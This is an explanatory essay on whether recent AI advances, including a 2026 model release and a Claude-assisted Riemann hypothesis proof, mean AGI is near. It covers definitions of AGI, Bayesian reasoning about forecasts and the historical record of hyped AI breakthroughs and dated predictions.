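# Does a run of AI breakthroughs mean that general intelligence is near?

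## What counts as a breakthrough, and what would it mean for general intelligence to be near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, counts it among the central aims of AI research since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, usually considered the start of the field. According to Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it among computer scientists from 2001.

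Since the 1950s, researchers and companies have presented one advance after another as the step that would lead to AGI, and each time more work remained. Two such moments came in the autumn of 2026. On 3 September OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and within days Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", according to Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. He had worked out the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. A day later the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two bodies connected with the proof-checking language Lean, certified the proof of the classical hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

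Elon Musk responded to the proof by saying that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had arrived. He named no model and gave no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice; the exchange appears in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). A run of such advances may be a reason to expect AGI soon or to distrust the next announcement. It is hard to tell which because people use the word "breakthrough" to mean several things.

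### The advance, the announcement and two claims

A breakthrough, strictly, is an advance that gives AI systems an ability they lacked. It usually comes with an announcement, and often with claims that the new ability is general and that this advance, or the next one, is the last major insight AGI needs. The second claim is a final-step claim. The release of Astra involved an advance, an announcement and both claims.

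The advance can be measured. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Humans can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software (the "harness") also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Further runs can settle disagreements about the two scores.

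The announcement was a scheduled OpenAI event, and an announcement doesn't always coincide with a confirmed advance. When Alpöge posted his four-page note on the Riemann hypothesis, he had published no proof that a human could read, and reviewers still had to establish that the theorem in his files was the famous one, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explained. The result went without independent confirmation for a day. Announcements made close together can also be confused with one another. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to another prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A different and more capable internal model had produced it, and the AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), declined to count it as an ability of Astra's.

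A generality claim is about how far the new ability carries over to other kinds of task. ARC Prize made a modest one when it called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" and added that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. Results on unrelated tasks are the natural check on such a claim. OpenAI's figures, as collected by the AGI Society, include 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. The two percentages are not on the same scale, but near-perfect performance on the first test did not bring near-perfect performance on the second.

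OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the final-step claim without giving an exact date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. If he is right, at most one major insight is still missing, and it will go into the next model. He had been blunter in April, when he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models can go was over, because "it is going to go to AGI". (Text models, or large language models, learn by predicting the next word of a passage.) Huang went further than the final-step claim, since on his account no steps remain.

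Someone can accept that an advance is a breakthrough without accepting that general intelligence is near. ARC Prize (2025) ranked "reasoning systems", language models that work through a problem at length before answering, on par with the invention of language models, but wrote in the same passage that AGI still needed new ideas. It later described Astra as a step change in capability but declined to call it AGI.

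### Near on which definition?

The AGI Society observed that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies' claims, told Huang much the same. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying "no evidence and no definitions".

The complaint matters because definitions of AGI differ. Legg and Goertzel described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of that year were already AGI because of the range of tasks they could attempt.

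Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind put such definitions on one scale by separating the range of tasks a system can do from how well it does them. They call a system general if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new ones. They set its level by how well it does most of those tasks.

| Level | Standard on most cognitive tasks | Definition that fits |
|---|---|---|
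| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg, and many others |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | – |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | OpenAI's charter |
| Superhuman | better than every human | artificial superintelligence |

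"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate writers. In September 2023, long before Astra, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging and rated no general system higher. They left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. AI that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human would be closest to their Competent level.

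Suppose a system reaches the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks in 2032 and the 99th percentile in 2045 (both dates are invented), and let "near" mean within ten years. Whether AGI is near in 2026 then depends on the standard used, even though the technology is the same. AGI arrived years ago by the Emerging standard, is near by the Competent standard, and is not near by the Exceptional standard.

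Other definitions use different criteria, not just higher or lower thresholds. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which concerns learning rather than existing knowledge. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, holds current systems to a similar standard in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, saying that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire internet. Davidson's definition also requires the machine to do the work for no more than a human would cost. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits, a threshold that a company might reach with a fairly limited product if it sold well enough.

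Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the result an "illusion of consensus". Even a single book can be the source of two different thresholds. Morris and colleagues place "artificial capable intelligence", a concept from Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 book, at the Competent level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote the same book's definition of AGI, which requires a machine to outperform the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

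Some researchers doubt that AGI refers to a threshold at all, and Brockman himself called it "this blurry thing". But a forecast needs a threshold that stays the same before and after the evidence comes in. According to Musser, the field spent decades moving the threshold after each advance so that machines still fell short, and the leading companies are now trying to erase it.

### Odds, base rates and hazard rates

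With a definition and a date in hand, "AGI is near" is either true or false, and a person can give it a probability. The probability someone holds before a piece of evidence is the prior; the probability after taking the evidence into account is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, most simply in terms of odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

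posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The rule follows from the formula for conditional probability, P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). The same formula holds for not-H, and dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E).

A medical test with invented numbers shows how this works. A clinic screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a certain disease. The test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 9% of people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/9, or 10. The prior odds of disease are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. A positive result raises them to 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer, since 90 sick people and 891 healthy people test positive, and 90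 out of 981 is about 9%. Most people who test positive are therefore healthy, even though the test is fairly good.

For patients whose symptoms already give them a 50% chance of having the disease, a positive result on the same test raises the odds from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but the conclusions are very different. A test that came out positive for 90% of both sick and healthy people would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so its result shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

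For AGI, the hypothesis is that it is near, and the evidence is either an advance or an announcement. These are different pieces of evidence, each with its own likelihood ratio. Clinicians can estimate a test's likelihood ratio by counting results among patients with and without a disease. Nobody has observed thousands of histories of AI, some with AGI near and some with it far, and counted how often each kind contained a system like Astra, so the two probabilities have to come from argument.

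The 1 in 100 in the screening example is a base rate, which is how often something has happened or turned out to be true in past cases of a given kind. Those cases are called the reference class. Choosing one takes judgement, since the same patient may belong both to the class of people screened and to the class of people with symptoms. Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had the same difficulty with AGI. He tried several reference classes, including ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and got a wide range of estimates.

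To estimate when an event will happen, we need more than a base rate of this kind. A useful quantity is the hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. For example, if the hazard rate is a constant 5% a year, the chance that the event happens within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At 2% a year, it is about 18%. Hazard rates can also change over time. A pump becomes more likely to fail as its parts wear, whereas a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying next year however old it is.

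In Davidson's model, the hazard falls as failures accumulate. He asked what someone could reasonably believe in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not yet arrived. In one version, he set the chance of success in the first year at 1/300. With his settings, the hazard after *n* years without success is 1/(300 + *n*), or about 1/365 by 2021. Compounded from 2021 to 2036, that gives a roughly 4% chance of AGI. Versions that counted researchers or computing power instead of calendar years gave higher probabilities. His central estimate was about 8%, though he also found values from 1% to 18% plausible.

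Sixty-five years of failure lowered the estimated annual chance of achieving general intelligence only slightly, because anyone who started at 1 in 300 a year would not have strongly expected success by then. Davidson also deliberately left out any judgement of how far AI had come. His figure is therefore a prior, and what AI systems have since learned to do belongs in the likelihood ratio used to update it.

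### Momentum and fatigue

Few people multiply odds when they read the news. A common response is to reason from momentum, expecting AI progress to continue because it has so far. Brockman gave Stratechery a version of this view when he said that "if you zoom out, everything's an exponential", and that the separate paradigm shifts show up only on a closer look. On this view, it matters little which method produced the latest result, because another has always come along. Benchmark scores lend the view some plausibility. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. People who reason this way also expect objections to become outdated quickly. One reader told LeCun that he sounded like the reader had in 2024, when the reader mocked ChatGPT for failing to count the letter R in "strawberry".

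The opposite response is fatigue. People who feel it remember earlier announcements that were just as confident, often came from people with something to sell, and were not followed by AGI. Marcus called Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", and Huang's company had made the hardware he was praising. When a problem is solved, these people mostly turn to the next unsolved one, as LeCun did when he went straight from the Riemann hypothesis to driving lessons. Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, has been using Astra. He told Musser that it only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

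## Which AI advances were taken for the key to general intelligence, and what became of them?

### Theorem provers and the first forecasts

The record that makes people wary of AI announcements begins with the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in logic that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had written by 1956. It looked for proofs using heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing promising steps, because trying every possible sequence of steps would have taken far too long. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018), it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The group's next program, the General Problem Solver, compared the current state of a problem with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference.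 It solved problems in logic and trigonometry, and its steps closely matched those of human solvers.

The first claim of generality is in Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), a talk that Simon gave on 14 November 1957 to operations researchers, who apply mathematics to management decisions. He told them that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" such machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that, but he made four other predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. A computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer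 programs or qualitative statements about them. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

The talk also described what computers could not yet do. A problem is well-structured if someone can state it in numbers, say exactly what counts as a solution and apply a known method. Simon contrasted this with an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who is looking for words. He and Newell admitted that most executive decisions were closer to the second kind and warned that successful heuristic programs were "still very few", but they believed that heuristics had begun to solve ill-structured problems too. The Logic Theorist worked with symbols instead of numbers and without a guaranteed method. But a logic exercise has a clear goal, so the program's success was no evidence about problems whose goals are vague.

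STUDENT then solved algebra problems stated in English (1964), and ELIZA held a simple therapeutic conversation (1966). Brey (2001) writes in *Hubert Dreyfus* that these early results helped make the field's ambitious claims credible. The two best-known forecasts date from these years. Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Brey dates the forecast to 1965, with 1985 as the deadline, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which would make the deadline 1980. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

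Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was talking about human-level intelligence. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some work, such as face-to-face service and handling rough, irregular surroundings. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines could also do, if the machines are worth more elsewhere. The passage therefore qualifies Simon's forecast about employment more than his forecast about what machines would be able to do.

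The most extravagant forecast of the period is probably not genuine. Darrach (1970), in *Life* magazine, quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a rebuttal. Muehlhauser lists other errors in the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagined the robot exploring the moon for months when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

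Not everyone in the field shared Simon and Minsky's views. Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* that AI researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" about what they expected to do. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. The field had already had some disappointments by then, so the respondents may have been more hopeful a decade earlier.

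The early programs had no way to keep a search manageable as problems grew. If each step of a proof offers ten choices, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps, but 100 billion billion of twenty. James Lighthill, who reviewed AI research in 1972, blamed this "combinatorial explosion" for much of the disappointment in the field (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*). Heuristics cut the number of sequences to examine, but on larger problems there were still too many.

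According to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, the languages that Newell's group created for the Logic Theorist introduced list processing, recursion and stacks, which programmers now take for granted, and the General Problem Solver was the model for AI research for almost a decade. Newell increasingly worked on the inflexibilities that kept these programs from becoming a general theory of mind, as National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997) records.

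### The perceptron and its publicity

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, based his perceptron on the brain instead of on logic. It had a grid of light sensors with random connections to a layer of "association units", which sent signals to a response unit. At first it responded to pictures at random. During training the experimenter forced the right response, and the association units active at that moment gained strength, so similar pictures later tended to produce the same response.

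Rosenblatt (1958) calculated how well a perceptron would learn to tell squares from circles. After seeing 100 of each, a perceptron with 100 association units for each response would be right 92% of the time on a figure it had seen before and 85% of the time on a new one, compared with 50% for guessing. The result for new figures was the important one because it meant the machine would have learned to tell the shapes apart without a programmer describing either.

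Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron as a machine that would soon perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He also reported that the version he had developed so far could not form classes by itself and, when left alone, ended up giving the same response to everything. His claims went well beyond recognizing shapes such as squares and circles. Chauvet quotes the project's objectives, in which such devices were expected "ultimately" to translate languages and solve problems by inductive logic. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote Rosenblatt's 1959 statement that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas".

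In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961), Rosenblatt blamed some of the hostility to his work on the popular press, which he said had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". One Oklahoma newspaper had called the perceptron a Frankenstein monster. He now wrote that it was "first and foremost a brain model" and that he was not mainly concerned with inventing devices for artificial intelligence. The newspapers exaggerated, but Rosenblatt had given them material. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes to Rosenblatt himself the claim that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. None of these claims included a date.

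In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of the perceptron. For example, no choice of weights lets a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which means firing when exactly one input is 1. The unit fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *θ*. With both inputs at 0 it must not fire, so *θ* is at least 0. With either input alone at 1 it must fire, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each greater than *θ*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than *θ*, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1.

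A network with a "hidden" layer of units between input and output can solve XOR. Rosenblatt's 1961 book already had chapters on multi-layer perceptrons and a section on "back-propagating" error correction, in which errors at the output guide changes to earlier connections. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that Minsky and Papert, his most influential critics, ignored these chapters in their mathematics and then offered an "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to more layers was "sterile". By 1970 only a few poorly funded groups still worked on neural networks. About 1986, fifteen years after Rosenblatt's death, scientists solved XOR with a hidden layer, according to IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026), and the design became the foundation of modern deep learning. Researchers had previously lacked a practical way to train hidden layers, a problem Rosenblatt had been working on.

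### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

From the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, the builders of expert systems had a more modest aim. They interviewed specialists and wrote what they learned into a program as if-then rules. A medical system, for example, would match a symptom to the rules that mentioned it and suggest a possible cause. The expert system R1 worked out the parts needed for computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont used 100 expert systems and estimated that they saved it $10 million a year.

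Few people took expert systems for the last step to general intelligence. Muehlhauser found only three forecasts of human-level machine intelligence published by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power instead of citing expert systems. He concluded that the excitement was mainly about useful, narrow programs. Dhar writes in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* that there was still some tendency to treat expert performance as proof of intelligence. A 1982 article in *Fortune* went further and opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough to "genuine intelligence", but most of it was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work.

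Japan came closest to setting a date for general intelligence when it announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with its own research consortium. The Japanese project ended in 1992 without producing the computers it had promised. Some senior researchers had been sceptical of the wider boom at its height. In 1984, Minsky and Roger Schank told *Fortune* that expert systems used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that significant advances would need new breakthroughs in programming.

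Expert systems could not acquire knowledge on their own. Extracting it from specialists could take years or even decades, Dhar writes, and rules that made sense in isolation often had unwanted effects once a system contained many others. The programs also made mistakes of common sense, and common sense proved hard to separate from specialised knowledge. These difficulties led researchers to develop better methods for reasoning with uncertain evidence and to move towards programs that learned rules from data.

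### Chess, photographs and Go

Some of the first AI researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior", according to Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, few experts made that claim. By then, chess programs had been improving for four decades without becoming better at anything else. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on specialised chips and scored them with rules that engineers had tuned with help from strong players. Those rules did not apply to language, or even to another board game.

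Machine learning had meanwhile replaced hand-written rules in much of AI, but people still had to prepare the data. To use a medical scan, for example, someone had to describe its contents in terms such as "inflammation" or "large spots on the liver", which Dhar calls a major bottleneck. Deep neural networks reduced this work by learning useful features directly from the image. Early layers pick out lines and colours, and later ones combine them to detect windows or street signs. In 2012 a deep neural network won the main annual competition in image recognition by a wide margin. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of photographs, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

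Chauvet writes that by 2018 such successes had raised academic and public expectations of autonomous systems with human-level intelligence. The critics he cites asked whether abilities learned on one task would transfer to other tasks or to unfamiliar situations. They had good reason to ask, since a network that classified photographs could do nothing else unless engineers retrained it.

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, combined deep networks with search. One network picked out promising moves and another estimated who was winning. In 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. It was more general than Deep Blue because one learning method worked for all three games, though each game still needed its own training run.

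In 2021 David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo work, and three colleagues made a much broader claim in *Reward Is Enough*. They suggested that agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward could be a solution to artificial general intelligence, but they set no date. AlphaZero had exact rules, an undisputed winner at the end of each game and the chance to play millions of games easily. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy has none of these advantages, so AlphaZero was still solving what Simon and Newell had called well-structured problems.

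### Language models up to GPT-4

Language models went further in crossing that line. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which it had trained on a very large collection of text. The model could often perform a task after being given a few examples in its input, without further training. ChatGPT, a conversational system built on a later version, followed in November 2022. Dhar says earlier paradigms lacked abilities such as working out what "it" refers to in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was wet", and what it refers to when "tired" replaces "wet". He reports a conjecture that predicting the next word was about the right difficulty, had plenty of free data, and could be done well only by a model that learned a great deal else about the world.

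Dhar calls the paradigm that began with these models "General Intelligence" and writes that knowledge now transfers "seamlessly across applications and to novel situations". His own examples qualify this claim. When earlier versions of ChatGPT were told that a trophy would not fit into a suitcase because "it" was too small, they took "it" to be the trophy. Later versions correctly chose the suitcase, but Dhar still judged that machines had less common sense than people.

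The best-known claim about GPT-4 came from Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues there tested an early version on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), they concluded that it could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. They did not claim that it was the final step to AGI, and they raised the possibility that further progress would need a paradigm beyond next-word prediction. They also discussed weaknesses in planning, long-term memory and learning from experience. GPT-4 wrote its answers one word at a time, could not revise them, and often failed at tasks that required working out the end before writing the beginning. The reasoning models released from late 2024 partly addressed this weakness.

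### The cases compared

| Year | Advance | Claim about generality | What it did unlock | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–61 | Logic Theorist, General Problem Solver | Simon: any human work within 20 years (1960 or 1965); Minsky: AI "substantially solved" within a generation (1967) | Heuristic search, list processing | Control over combinatorial explosion; handling of vague goals |
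| 1958 | Perceptron | Rosenblatt: "ultimately" translation and inductive reasoning; no date | Learning from examples | A practical way to train hidden layers |
| 1970s–80s | Expert systems | Mostly narrow | Commercial use of specialist knowledge | Learning, common sense |
| 1981 | Fifth Generation project | Intelligent computers within ten years | Little that later AI systems used | The promised computers |
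| 1997 | Deep Blue | Few claims in 1997; in the 1950s, chess as the core of intelligence | Chess above champion level | Any ability outside chess |
| 2012 | Deep learning | Rising expectations of human-level systems; no single forecast | Learning directly from images and sound | Transfer between tasks |
| 2016–17 | AlphaGo, AlphaZero | Silver and colleagues (2021): reward may be enough for AGI; no date | One learning method for several games | Progress without exact rules and clear scores |
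| 2020–23 | GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Bubeck and colleagues: an early, incomplete AGI | Many language tasks with one model | Planning, long-term memory, continued learning |

Seven of the eight advances gave machines a new ability, and the eighth, the Fifth Generation, was a plan. Most also left something that later researchers used. The perceptron is the clearest example, since today's language models descend distantly from it. Deep Blue is the weakest, because AlphaZero learned to score positions instead of using hand-tuned scoring like Deep Blue's.

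The list favours this conclusion, however, because it contains the advances people remember, which tend to be the ones that worked. Early machine translation also attracted money and attention, until an American advisory committee reported in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon. The US government then cancelled all its funding for such work. A table of every approach that looked promising in the 1960s would show more failures like the Fifth Generation's.

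A second apparent pattern, that people named the missing ability only afterwards, holds for some advances but not others. It is true of the perceptron, where the critique came eleven years after Rosenblatt's first claims, and largely true of expert systems, whose builders discovered how badly rules interacted by writing thousands of them. Other gaps were named from the start. Simon and Newell described ill-structured problems in the same talk in which they said that machines could think. In 1961 the mathematician Claude Shannon listed pattern recognition, judgement and insight as unusually difficult for computers. He suspected that some of these problems would need a different type of machine, whose individual components had no simple, easily described function, which is a fair description of a neural network. Bubeck and colleagues published GPT-4's weaknesses along with their claim.

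In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus also argued that computers could not recognise patterns as people do unless they could take account of context and separate essential features from inessential ones. Muehlhauser read this critique half a century later and found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He thought he would probably have found it convincing in 1965, but could not be sure because he already knew how AI research had turned out. Another critic, the librarian Mortimer Taube, had argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser found that argument unpersuasive. Minsky and Papert were right about single-layer perceptrons but wrong about what more layers could do. A reader in the 1960s could find several accounts of what machines lacked, but had no easy way to tell which would prove correct.

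## How often have claims of this kind been right?

AGI has not arrived, so every claim that it was near is either false or still open. The success rate is therefore zero, which is not very informative. To learn more, researchers have collected forecasts that gave dates and examined who made them, how far ahead the dates were, and whether forecasters have changed their habits.

### Forecasts with dates

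*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on 257 predictions about AI published since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. He used the date unchanged when the prediction was for superintelligence or for something a little below human level.

About a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead (21 of the 62 classed as expert and 13 of the other 33). This seemed to confirm the old complaint that AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala mention the cynical explanation that such a date makes a researcher's work look relevant but comes too late to embarrass the researcher. They found no support for the popular suspicion that forecasters pick dates just in time for AI to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell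 within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts forecast no differently from anyone else, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast rested on "expert authority" instead of, say, a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was a mistake.

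Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. The resulting *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* has 65 forecasts. Armstrong recounted with the new groupings and found that 36% of forecasts were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead. This cluster is weaker than the original one, because the same share of forecasts now falls in a window 50% wider. The dates were read slightly differently in the two counts, so the comparison is rough. The share was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI, though there were only about 13 of them, and 27% among other AI researchers. So forecasters seem to have a mild preference for dates a decade or two away, and it comes mostly from AGI researchers.

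Even a strong cluster would not prove that forecasters were ignoring the evidence. Someone who puts the chance of AGI at a constant 3% a year has a median date about 23 years away. If a decade passes without AGI and nothing else changes their mind, their median is still about 23 years away. Muehlhauser traced a 1962 guess by the mathematician I. J. Good that machines would begin improving themselves explosively in 1978. In 1970, Good expected a machine far beyond human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. The dates alone don't show whether he was careless or had learned in the meantime that the problem was harder than he thought.

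Armstrong and Sotala also compared 15 forecasts that had already failed with the whole collection, found that the two looked alike, and suspected that recent forecasters were making the same mistakes as their predecessors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why the similarity does not support that suspicion. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person forecast AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the twelve forecasts have failed: three ten-year forecasts, two twenty-year forecasts and one thirty-year forecast. The failures are mostly short forecasts, even though people forecast in the same way throughout. If the failures in a real collection look like the whole, the newer forecasts must differ from the older ones.

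Comparing old and new forecasts directly avoids this problem. In the cleaned data, the share of people expecting AI within any given number of years differs by at most about 15 percentage points between forecasts made before 2000 and those made later, a gap that could easily be chance. The exceptions are the six forecasts from before 1980, which were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But the 1972 survey of computer scientists, with about ten times as many respondents, had a median of about fifty years, so the field as a whole was less optimistic than those six forecasts.

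People who volunteer a forecast are not a representative sample of people who have an opinion. AI Impacts matched public forecasts with surveys of similar groups, and in about half of the comparisons the survey median was later than the public forecast, typically by around a decade. The collection also depends on where its compilers looked. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. In his own reading, he came across several forecasts that the compilers had missed.

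The median date in the pre-2000 forecasts was 2024, so at least half of them have now failed. It is harder to say how badly they failed. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists vague wording and a lack of stated probabilities among the usual obstacles to scoring old forecasts. Someone who thought AGI was 55% likely by 2024 and someone who was certain of it both appear in the data as "2024", but the first made a much smaller mistake.

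Forecasts about narrower abilities over shorter periods are easier to score, and their record is more mixed. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers estimated when machines would reach various milestones. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had since progressed faster than they expected in writing text and computer code, and more slowly in playing games and in robotics. He gave the researchers some credit for predicting which areas would move fastest. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes Ajeya Cotra's and Peter Wildeford's forecasts for AI in 2025, made at the end of 2024, as very accurate. Other confident short-range forecasts failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists.

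### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have made bad forecasts too, usually by saying that a machine would never do something. Mortimer Taube, the librarian who used Gödel's theorem against machine intelligence, also argued that translation requires intuition and that computers cannot have it, according to Muehlhauser. Millions of people now use machine translation. Hubert Dreyfus often wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer", though the rest of his argument shows that he meant one programmed with 1960s methods. He was largely right about those methods, but wrong about digital computers in general.

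Recent sceptics have sometimes been proved wrong much sooner. In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, not even a future "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models released within about a year could say what happens to the object. In March 2022 Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The following month OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, a far better image generator than its predecessor, and in March 2023 it released GPT-4. Marcus had also complained that language models were unreliable and made things up, which remained true for years.

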